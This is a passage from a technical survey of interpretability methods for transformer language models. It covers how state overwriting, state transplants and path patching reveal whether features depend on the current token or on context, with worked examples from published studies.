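They inspected roughly 50 features for each of about 20 prompts. Only 13 features, spread over 8 of the prompts, were interpretable and promoted suitable words. One, which promotes "metal" and "silver", appeared in a prompt about substances that are not gases at room temperature. Another, which promotes "Windows" and ".exe", appeared in a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. For the remaining prompts, either the features made no sense or the attribution fell entirely on the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the MLP output that its features do not capture.

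These are good illustrations, but 13 out of roughly 1,000 inspections can't show how common such features are. The low yield is weak evidence against construction, since the SAE may lack features for what the model builds. The score also measures only a feature's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers.

The 13 features also may not represent negated phrases at all. The "metal" feature would probably be active in a text about mining that contains no negation. On these prompts it must depend on context, because the last token does not refer to metals, but it may respond to metals as a topic that the model has inferred from "not a gas".

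To test whether such a feature depends on the combination, a researcher could apply the reasoning from the true/false task to its pre-activation $z$ at the last position. That takes four prompts, which pair "not" and "indeed" with "gas" and "liquid":

$$I = z_{\text{not gas}} - z_{\text{indeed gas}} - z_{\text{not liquid}} + z_{\text{indeed liquid}}$$

If the two words contribute independently, $I$ is zero. A value far from zero means the feature responds to the combination. The researcher could then repeat the measurement with a first-plus-current mask at "gas" and "liquid" from the first layer on. If $I$ fell to zero, the model would need information about "not" to reach those positions before they pass information on. If $I$ stayed the same, the model could combine the words elsewhere, for example at the last position, which can still attend to "not" directly.

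## Overwriting the states at earlier positions

A researcher can overwrite the states at earlier positions that the current position reads, instead of masking attention edges. The replacement can remove all the information at those positions, only the results of later processing, or a single fact, so researchers can test more specific questions than they can with a mask.

### Noise, frozen states and states from another prompt

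Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, compared several replacements on models released in 2023. A token's state has two uses in a decoder: the model processes it further at its own position, and later positions read it through attention. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz wanted to know in which layers the second use matters. They therefore changed the states at earlier positions from some layer $k$ on and left the current position's own state alone. They used four kinds of replacement:

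- **Shuffled states.** They put the entries of each state in random order.
- **Random vectors.** They drew random numbers and scaled each vector to the length of the state it replaced.
- **Frozen states.** Each earlier position $i$ kept its layer-$k$ state in all later layers, so $x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{k}$ for every $\ell > k$.
- **States from another prompt.** In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from a second prompt.

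The first three affected all earlier positions, and the last affected only the name of the country. The noise (shuffled or random) replaced the original states only once, after layer $k$, and the model then ran normally. Once is enough because each earlier position receives information only from itself and the positions before it, all of which now hold noise. From layer $k+1$ on, the only usable information about the context is in the current position's own state.

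The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each, on naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering 1,000 questions about paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, and summarising 100 news articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so for sums such as "1+2+3=" the researchers used Llemma 7B, a model trained on mathematics. It solved about 80% of the problems with two numbers and 50% of those with three. The table shows the layer from which a replacement left the score roughly unchanged.

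| Task | Model | Freezing harmless from | Noise harmless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | about layer 15 | about layers 20–25 |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | layer 16 | last 10% of layers |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | about layer 20 | layers 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | layer 25 | never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral | layer 30 | never fully |
| News summaries | Llama 2 | about layer 20 | never fully |

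On the capitals task, the score rose abruptly with layer in almost all cases. Replacing the states at layers up to a certain one reduced the model to near chance, and the model did much better when the replacement came soon after that layer. This layer ranged from 8 (Llama 2 with frozen states) to 25 (Yi with shuffled states). In arithmetic, the score rose gradually.

Replacing "Italy" with "France" gave similar results. Swaps in roughly the first two thirds of the network made the models answer "Paris", but after swaps in the last third they still answered "Rome".

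Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tried skipping attention from a given layer on. For capitals, SQuAD and summaries, this had a similar effect to shuffling the states. In arithmetic, it reduced Llemma to chance whichever layer they started from. Llemma may need to read the numbers until the last layer, but skipping attention also removes what a position reads from itself and from the first token, so the result doesn't show which of the three Llemma needs.

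### What each replacement controls for

Any edit can do damage simply because the model has never received such a state. Scaling the random vectors to the original length reduces this risk. The model normalises a state before computing keys and values, so the length hardly affects them, but it affects how quickly the updates from later layers outweigh the noise. Shuffled states keep more of the original than random vectors do, because they contain the same values in a different order, including the few very large entries that real states often have. On the capitals task, the two kinds of noise became harmless at similar depths, so the exact distribution of the entries seems to matter little there.

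Both kinds of noise also overwrote the first token, so some of the damage may come from losing an attention sink rather than the context. A drop in performance may therefore exaggerate how much the model needs the context. Little or no drop is still good evidence that the model no longer needs it.

Noise also causes less disruption in a long text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions with independent random values, the average of those values is only about a tenth as long as a single one, so the head's output is close to zero. In an addition problem of four or five tokens, most of the noise remains after averaging, which may partly explain why it disrupted arithmetic so much.

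Freezing tests whether the earlier positions need further processing after layer $k$, because it keeps everything they had gathered by then. On the capitals task, freezing was harmless from about layer 15, but noise was not harmless until at least layer 20. Between those layers, the last position apparently still reads from the earlier ones, but their states from layer 15 are good enough. Freezing could also do damage of its own, because layers above $k$ have to read states from a depth they were not trained on, but this objection doesn't matter where freezing is harmless.

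For features, the most useful variant might be to freeze the context at its embeddings. The current position could then read every earlier word, but not anything the model had computed at earlier positions by combining words. A feature that depends on "Eiffel" and "Tower" only as separate words could still activate, but one that depends on the combined name at "Tower" probably would not, unless the current position can combine the words itself.

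A researcher can predict the result of inserting a state from another prompt, whereas noise can only make an answer worse, and a worse answer has many possible causes. When "Rome" turns into "Paris", the model must have read the new state and used its information about the country. The swap at "Italy" kept working until about two thirds of the way through the model, which suggests that the state at the country's name was important until then in these short questions. If other positions had copied the country early and the last position had relied on those copies, the swap would have stopped working early too.

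### Context that the model has already gathered

A model can depend on the context even if it tolerates noise at earlier positions in its late layers. Every question in the capitals task ends in the same question mark, so a model that used only the last token would give the same answer to all 194 questions. If the model still answers "Rome" when every earlier position holds noise from layer 25 on, it must have brought information about Italy into the last position before that layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz accordingly describe two phases, in which a position first gathers information from earlier tokens and then mostly processes what it has.

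For features, noise added at a late layer therefore has the same weakness as a mask that starts late. A test for lexical features has to overwrite the context before the first attention layer, so that the current position reads only processed noise from earlier positions. Comparing the result with a run on the isolated token shows how much the noise itself disturbs the feature.

Later work on newer models supports the two phases, with some qualifications. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B (2024) on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer at a time, only at positions up to a randomly chosen point, and measured what changed at the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the top. Yet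 the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token at their own position. Later positions therefore make little use of what the late layers compute, which agrees with the results for frozen states.

In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) removed or kept the states of single positions in Llama 3.1 8B. The last token's state became the most critical in later layers, as we would expect if it had gathered the information by then.

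The results on arithmetic are harder to reconcile. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state at one position in one layer with an average state, which they call residual erasure. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and erasing one in later layers had minimal effect. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz overwrote all earlier positions in Llemma, the noise did harm until the last 10% of the layers. The models differ, and so do the interventions. Erasing one position leaves all the others intact, including any that have already copied its content. The last position could therefore still read from the context in late layers without needing the original state of any one token.

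### Reading a name that is in the prompt

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what the other positions contribute when a model only has to repeat a name. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They used 100 names in five templates. They counted an answer as exact if it contained the name as written, and as inexact if it used other tokens for the same person, such as "Albert".

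In their main intervention, He and colleagues stopped only the tokens between the name and the answer from attending to the name, which changed those tokens' states. The last position could still attend to the name and to everything else. The researchers set the chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax, so, as in value zeroing, the remaining weights did not grow.

Almost half of the answers were then inexact. For example, the model answered "George" instead of "Orwell", and "J. R. R. Tolkien" instead of "Tolkien". It could still identify the person by reading the name directly, but it often could not reproduce the name's tokens. In two of the templates, many answers were wrong. In one of these, where the task is to pick the person's name from a list, the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel".

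In these two templates, the last position attended much less to the name in late layers once the tokens in between could no longer read it. When He and colleagues restored the last position's attention to the name to its original strength in every head, almost all answers became exact or inexact again. The tokens in between had therefore influenced where the last position attended. This kind of dependence on context is easy to overlook, because a feature at the last position may disappear when the researcher cuts an edge between two other positions, even though the last position can still read the token the feature represents.

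He and colleagues let the tokens in between attend to the name again in only two layers, either 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Each pair substantially increased the number of exact answers in both templates, and the earliest pair seemed to work best. A knockout that leaves even two layers open may therefore miss most of the effect, which is the leakage Geva and colleagues warned about.

In the opposite experiment, the tokens in between could read the name but the last position could not. Nearly all answers were wrong or contained no name. He and colleagues conclude that the tokens in between mostly guide attention and do not store the name.

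In a partial exception, adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" substantially increased the number of correct answers, though most were still wrong. Mismatched descriptions didn't help, and "a human" hardly did. The researchers infer that a fitting description can store the name. But the names are all famous, so the model might guess "Einstein" from "a physicist" without any stored information. A mismatched description would make such a guess wrong too, so that comparison can't rule out guessing. Replacing the name with a meaningless token while keeping the description would show how often the model guesses correctly.

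The study also suggests that models don't always finish gathering context early. In further experiments, He and colleagues let the last position attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the 36 layers. The model never answered correctly when the window was in the first half, but often did when it was around layer 20 or near the end. Blocking attention to the name in windows of eight layers caused the most failures at similar layers. When the answer is a word in the prompt, a model may still need to attend to it in its final layers. This is consistent with the low tolerance of noise on SQuAD, where the answer is also part of the text.

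### Indirect routes through other positions

The name had to reach the answer directly in most of those prompts. In general, though, information can also pass through positions in between, as in factual recall, and it has many ways of doing so. In a model with 32 layers, a position can read an earlier token directly in 32 layers. To receive it through one intermediate position, the first step must happen in an earlier layer than the second, which allows

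$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

combinations of layers for every intermediate position, not counting different heads or routes with more steps. Blocking the direct edge in every layer leaves all of these open.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such a route in a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Early layers copy the question's content into the punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer, and the answer position can read it there. When the question came last in the prompt, blocking the direct edge from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The paper therefore treats the drop as a measure of what reading the question directly adds, not of how much the answer depends on the question.

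Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, overwrote states to find out which of two routes image information normally takes to the last position. These models represent an image as a series of tokens before the text. The last position can attend to the image tokens directly, or the text tokens can attend to them first and pass the information on. For each question, the researchers copied the text tokens' states from a run on a different image, with a different answer, into the run on the original image in all layers. If the answer changed to the one for the other image, the model was relying on the text tokens for its information about the image. The researchers also blocked attention edges in all layers and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images.

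| Task | Answers following the replaced text states | Accuracy change, last position cut off from image | Accuracy change, text cut off from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object in the image | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

For object recognition, the text tokens contain the information as well as the image tokens, but the model's answer follows the image when the two disagree. This explains why the first two tests seem to conflict. Replacing the text states almost never changed the answer, which implies that the model normally uses the image tokens, yet blocking its access to those tokens did not impair recognition. In a third test, Salazar and colleagues showed the model an image of pure noise and inserted text states from the run on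 the real image. The model still recognised the object in 81.9% of cases.

If the researchers had only blocked the direct edge, they could have concluded that object recognition does not depend on it. Similarly, if a feature at "by" in "Beats Music is owned by" survives in a text-only model when a researcher blocks the edge from "by" to "Music", the information may have come through "owned", possibly only because the direct edge was gone. To test whether the feature needs "Music", the researcher has to replace that token in the input. If blocking only the direct edge removes the feature, the result is more informative, because the other routes were open and were not enough to preserve it.

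### Moving one state into an unrelated prompt

The reverse test keeps the state at the current position and changes its context. A researcher copies the state after layer $k$ into the last position of an unrelated prompt at the same layer and lets the model continue. If the position numbers match, this is equivalent to leaving the state in place and overwriting all earlier positions with states from the unrelated prompt. The test shows how much information about its original context the state contains.

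In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-J, which Geva and colleagues also used, to test whether a single state contains information about several upcoming tokens. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They moved the state at "in" into prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and checked whether the model still produced "New York City". Because a given prompt might not bring out everything in the state, they also trained a separate artificial prompt of ten vectors for each layer to make the continuation as likely as possible.

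The test used 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, with an average of 535 tokens of context. With the trained prompts, the model matched the original prediction for the token after next in more than 48% of cases at the best layer. A baseline that uses only the frequencies of token pairs reached 20.1%. The match rate for multi-token names was 44%, no higher than for other text, so the states held more than the endings of familiar names.

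In one of their examples, "Marty McFly from", the states at "from" in the earliest layers lead to continuations about places, which suit the word "from" after almost any name. Continuations about films appear from about layer 6 on, and around layer 25 the model produces "Back to the Future". The token "from" has nothing to do with that film, so its state must have contained information from "Marty McFly" and carried it into the new prompt.

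The 48% measures more than the content of the state, because Pal and colleagues supplied the correct preceding tokens when they tested a later token. A model that has just read "New" may well guess "York" without the transplanted state. Running the trained prompt with the same preceding tokens but without that state would be a stricter baseline than token pairs.

The layer at which the test works best is also hard to interpret. Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, but accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers. The middle-layer states may contain more information about later tokens, or a state inserted at a late layer may leave the following positions too few layers to use it. He et al. make this objection to transplants in general, because the layer of insertion also determines how many layers remain to process the state.

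A transplant can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the state contains. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) moved single states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it had to answer the same question directly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the GSM8K questions correctly without reasoning, but at least one transplanted state led to the right answer for 99.5% of the questions. However, the researchers tried every token of the reasoning in about half of the layers, so there were many chances to succeed on each question. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of these transplants still worked. The receiving prompt contained the full question, and in some cases any disturbance was apparently enough for the model to solve it.

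Even when the content of the transplanted state matters, the receiving model may do most of the reasoning. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods that move a state into a prompt with a question about it. On simple facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions correctly from a single transplanted state and 64% from the original text. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from a single state. On questions about countries' currencies, Llama answered 44% correctly from the reconstructed text and 31% from the transplanted state. A state can therefore contain enough of the original words for a model to work out the answer itself.

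Suppose researchers take the state at "gas" in "not gas" after layer 5, insert it into an unrelated prompt, and find that a feature in layer 14 becomes active. The state must have contained enough for layers 6 to 14 to produce the feature, but it may have held "not" and "gas" separately, and those layers may have combined them. The researchers should also transplant the state of "gas" from a run on that token alone. If the feature is equally active, it doesn't need the context that the first state carried. They also have to read the feature in a later layer than the one where they insert the state. In the same layer, the SAE's encoder receives exactly the inserted vector, so the feature's activation is the same as in the original run.

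If the transplanted state doesn't activate the feature, the missing information may still be at other positions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested this by transplanting windows of several neighbouring states. The language models predicted sequences generated by hidden Markov models, whose visible outputs depend on a state that can't be observed directly. Transplanting the current position's state alone transferred the prediction almost completely. When the windows excluded that position, the effect grew with their size, and the four to six preceding positions were often enough where a single output revealed little about the Markov model's hidden state. The same comparison for a feature would show whether the context it depends on is already in the current position's state or still has to come from neighbouring positions.

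## Path patching: which route carries the token and which carries the context

Overwriting the state at "Italy" changes the input to every later component that reads it. Path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, replaces only what one component passes to another, so it can show which parts of the model bring context to a feature and which bring the current token.

### Senders, receivers and frozen heads

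Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small (2019) completes sentences that contain two names. The method needs two texts of the same length, an original and an altered one. The sender is the component whose output the researcher replaces, usually an attention head. The receiver is a later input that the replacement may affect, such as the query of another head or the pre-activation of a feature. The test has four steps:

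1. Run the model on both texts and store the output of every component.
2. Start a third run on the original text. Give the sender its stored output from the altered text, and hold every other attention head at its stored output from the original text.
3. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps compute as usual, and record the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the model on the original text once more, with the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

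The change in the final output measures how important the route is. If the receiver is a feature, the researcher can read its activation in the third run and skip the fourth.

Freezing the other heads stops the sender from influencing the receiver through them, but not through MLPs, so a "direct" route here means one with no other attention head in between. This matters for features like the earlier feature B, which was active at "gas" in "natural gas" and got most of its pre-activation from MLPs. Suppose replacing "natural" with a neutral word has the same effect as removing it. If the MLPs recompute, replacing the attention output lowers the pre-activation from 3.0 to 0.4. If the researcher also freezes the MLPs, the pre-activation falls only to 2.7, and the route from "natural" looks unimportant. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any set of frozen components,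 including none, so a report of path patching should list which components were frozen.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains direct and total effects with three components, where A affects B both directly and through C. Changing A's output everywhere measures its total effect on B. Changing only the value that B receives from A measures the direct effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that ordinary patching can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which A affects B only through C.

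### Four runs for one feature

In this invented example, a feature at the second word of "not gas" has a bias of zero and a threshold of 1.0. Two routes lead to it, one through an MLP in layer 1 that transforms the embedding of "gas" and one through an attention head in layer 2 that reads from "not". On the original text, the MLP adds 1.2 to the feature's pre-activation and the head adds 0.9. On the altered text, "indeed liquid", they add 0.3 and 0.1. We ignore normalisation and the rest of the model.

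| Run | MLP output from | Head output from | Pre-activation | Activation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "not gas" | "not gas" | 2.1 | 100% |
| 2 | "indeed liquid" | "not gas" | 1.2 | 57% |
| 3 | "not gas" | "indeed liquid" | 1.3 | 62% |
| 4 | "indeed liquid" | "indeed liquid" | 0.4 | 0% |

Replacing the MLP's output lowers the pre-activation by 0.9, and replacing the head's output lowers it by 0.8. Together they account for the whole difference of 1.7 between the two texts. The feature stays active as long as at least one route keeps its original value. If the threshold were 1.5, the feature would need both routes, even though the four pre-activations would be the same. We can therefore use the pre-activations to measure how much each route contributes and the activations to check whether the feature needs both.

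Run 4 also serves as a check, because it should match an ordinary run on the altered text. If it doesn't, the researcher has missed a route. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves the general rule that replacing states has exactly the total effect if those states together cover every route from the changed words to the output. If some routes remain open, the effect can be larger than the total, since those routes may have been counteracting it. On a sentiment task in one model, replacing the states at the adjectives and verbs produced about 120% of the total effect.

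The head's output is not purely context, because its query comes from the current token. Suppose the head contributes its attention weight times the value of the earlier word, which is 3 for "not" and 0.5 for "indeed". With "gas" as the current token the weight is 0.3, and with "liquid" it is 0.2. If the researcher changes the text itself from "not gas" to "not liquid", the pre-activation becomes

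$$0.3 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.9$$

and the feature turns off. In run 2 it stayed active at 1.2, because the head's output still came from the original text. The token's total effect is therefore 1.2, of which 0.9 passes through the MLP and 0.3 through the head's query.

The two words also interact in this example. "Indeed gas" gives a pre-activation of 1.35, so the interaction measure $I$ from the negation experiments is 2.1 − 1.35 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.25. All of this interaction comes from the head attending more to the earlier word when the current token is "gas". The four runs alone would not have shown this, because they move the head's output as a whole.

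Using "indeed gas" as the altered text would have hidden the MLP route completely. The MLP's output is the same in both texts, so replacing it changes nothing, however much the feature depends on "gas". A contrast that changes only the context can never reveal dependence on the current token. Zhou and colleagues' prompt pairs had this limitation when they used a form of path patching on negation.

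### Finding the name that appears only once

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to", where the next word should be "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification, the model must identify which of the two names appears only once. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored an average of 3.56 higher than the repeated one, and it had the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences. For the altered text, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

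They started at the output and worked backwards. First they used each head as the sender and the final scores as the receiver. Then they made the queries of the heads they had found the new receivers, and so on. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The main steps, in the order in which the model carries them out, are as follows:

- **Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0)** work at the second "John" and attend to the first one. Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) do a similar job, but attend to the token after the first "John".
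- **S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10)** work at the last position. They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pass on what the earlier heads wrote there. The S stands for the subject, "John".
- **Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0)** also work at the last position. They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

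The S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced this input from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Path patching captures this change because its last step recomputes the name movers' attention weights. If the researchers had frozen those weights, they would have seen almost none of the effect.

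*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) measures how much of an effect researchers can miss by freezing attention patterns. It replaced the outputs of earlier attention layers and examined the heads that select between answer options. One test copied only the resulting attention patterns of these heads into an otherwise unchanged run. Another replaced the earlier outputs but held the patterns fixed. The patterns carried a substantial part of the effect, so a researcher who finds no effect with frozen patterns should repeat the test with recomputed ones.

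### Does the signal carry the name or its position?

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. The two normally agree, so the researchers wrote texts in which they conflict. For example, swapping the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but puts its first appearance before the other name.

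They copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each of these texts into the original run. They used ordinary activation patching, which recomputes everything afterwards, because the later heads influence each other and path patching would have suppressed those interactions. The table lists the names in order of appearance, with invented examples. A negative score means the model now prefers "John" to "Mary".

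| Names in the text supplying the signal | Token signal | Position signal | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Lisa, Paul, Paul | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Paul, Lisa, Paul | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

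Inverting the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while inverting the token signal alone was not. Wang and colleagues summarised the results as

$$\text{score difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the original score difference. The two signals act almost independently: inverting the position lowers the score by 4.54 when the token signal is original and by 4.93 when it is inverted.

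They then traced the position signal back to the second "John". When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from texts with an altered position signal, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from texts that had a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. These heads therefore send the S-inhibition heads information about where the name appeared before, but hardly any about which name it is. *InversionView* (2024) reached the same conclusion about induction head 5.5 by looking for texts on which the head produces nearly the same output.

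At the second "John", context supplies the position signal through attention. The token signal probably comes from the current token, whose identity is already in the state that the S-inhibition heads read, although Wang and colleagues did not trace that route separately. The position signal also depends on the current token, because attention can find the earlier "John" only by matching it with the current one. A feature that represented this signal would respond equally to "John" and "Paul" and still be compositional. Swapping both occurrences of the name would leave it unchanged, but swapping only the second would change it.

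Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Lengthening the start of the sentence did not affect the score, which fits this idea but also others. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

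### What later studies revised

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on a new dataset with more names and sentence templates. The position signal had a weight of 2.005 and the token signal 0.768, so position again mattered more than twice as much.

Assigning each signal to particular heads has been harder. *MIB* tested every subset of the four S-inhibition heads and chose 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and 8.10 for the token. But head 7.9 alone fitted the token signal about equally well, with a mean squared error of 2.80 compared with 2.82. Even the best fits were poor. An error of 2.82 means a typical miss of about 1.7 in the score difference, which is larger than the change from inverting the token signal (about 1.5). *Talking Heads* (2024) found that scaling a single component of head 8.10 controls which of the two positions the name mover avoids,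 so this head can't carry only the token signal. A whole head is probably too coarse a unit to separate the two signals.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no altered text. For one head attending to one token, they split the incoming states into contributions from earlier components and removed the most influential contributions until the attention weight fell below a threshold. They then repeated this for the components those contributions came from. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first.

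Name mover 9.9 received very different signals in the two groups. When the right answer was the second name, four heads marked it with a signal that an automated description calls "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer was the first name, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over both orders, so their single position signal may combine two mechanisms. The descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description.

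Other models may not use this circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for heads with the same attention patterns in three models of about one billion parameters. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, but removing those that looked like name movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, removing the previous-token heads slightly raised accuracy, and the task depended on late heads that attend to the subject. A head's attention pattern alone therefore does not establish what information the head contributes to the answer.

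### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single senders to any set of routes between input and output. A hypothesis in their framework is a list of important routes. To test it, they rewrite the computation so that each route starts from its own copy of the input. For example, a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and a residual stream computes

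$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

In this formula, $x$ appears four times, once for each route. With separate copies, it becomes

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output, the researchers set $x_3$ to the altered text and the other copies to the original. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. The same method can give a current token its original value on the route through an MLP and an altered value on the route through a head's query, which separates the two effects in the "not gas" example.

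When several routes are unimportant, they all receive the same altered text. Otherwise, a later component might combine signals from different texts into an input that no real text would produce.

To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide the average absolute change in the output when only the unimportant routes carry the altered text ($U$) by the change when all routes do ($T$):

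$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{U}{T}$$

For the pre-activations in the four-run example, keeping only the MLP's output at its original value leaves an error of 0.8 out of 1.7, so this route explains 53%. The head's output explains the other 47%. The percentages add up to 100% here because the pre-activation is a simple sum, but they don't always do so.

### How much of induction the hypotheses explained

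Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure to study induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. If "Beats Music" has appeared in a text, an induction head at the next "Beats" attends to the earlier "Music" and predicts it again. They used a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and measured the prediction loss on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. Here, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than altering every route through the two induction heads.

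The initial hypothesis was that each of an induction head's three inputs has a single source. Under this hypothesis, the value would come only from the embedding of "Music", and the query only from the embedding of the second "Beats". The key at "Music" would come only from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and so records that "Beats" came before "Music".

The second version allowed more routes. The value could now depend on "Music" through any first-layer head as well as through the embedding, and the query could depend on the second "Beats" in the same ways. The key could depend on the preceding "Beats" through any first-layer head, but not on earlier tokens.

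| Input to the induction heads | Explained by initial hypothesis | Explained by second version |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The rise for the value and the query comes entirely from the same token reaching the head by more routes. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, so they can transform the current token much as an MLP does. If the researchers had counted only the embedding as the token's contribution, they would have attributed too much of the remainder to context. Similarly, a feature that matches no embedding can seem to depend on context when it actually depends on the current token.

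For the second version, they computed the query from the original text's last token, preceded by context from another text. This resembles an isolated-token run, but with random context instead of none. The input has a normal length, but the random words may affect the result, so the average over many altered texts is more reliable than any single one.

The key improved little, which suggested that it depends on tokens further back. The researchers therefore let the key and query depend on a window of three tokens, so that the heads could match longer sequences. This raised the proportion explained for all three inputs together to 55.2%.

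To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where the patched model's loss differed from the original's. One of the two heads also seemed to attend to earlier words that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the preceding words matched. Adding the routes for this second behaviour raised the explained share of the effect to 73.5%. The rest remained unexplained, even though the model had only two layers and the heads' attention patterns looked like textbook induction.

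### When a route counts as sufficient

A set of routes is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour stays the same while every other route carries activations from the altered text. The proportion explained measures how close a hypothesis comes to this, but there is no agreed cutoff. A hypothesis that includes every route scores 100% by definition, so the score means little without the number of routes included. If the altered text makes the model do extremely badly, $T$ is very large and even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%.

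A set of routes can be sufficient even when other routes also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority is enough to produce the output although every component votes. Similarly, the current token and the context may each be enough to activate a feature, as with the French-text feature at "bonjour".

How researchers average results also matters. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of 26 heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit's average score difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. But a circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can still have the right average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute difference between the circuit and the full model on each example before averaging. Even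 an average of absolute differences can hide rare failures. When *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the same circuit with the full model on a million pairs of texts, the worst mismatches varied considerably with the object and place mentioned in the sentence, though neither should affect the choice of name.

A circuit that produces the right answer on its own may also work differently inside the full model. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name, so that both names appear twice and looking for a duplicate no longer identifies the answer. The full model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit alone did better than the full model on such texts, partly because some of its S-inhibition heads attended more to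 the right occurrence. Some heads therefore behave differently when the rest of the model is held at average values.

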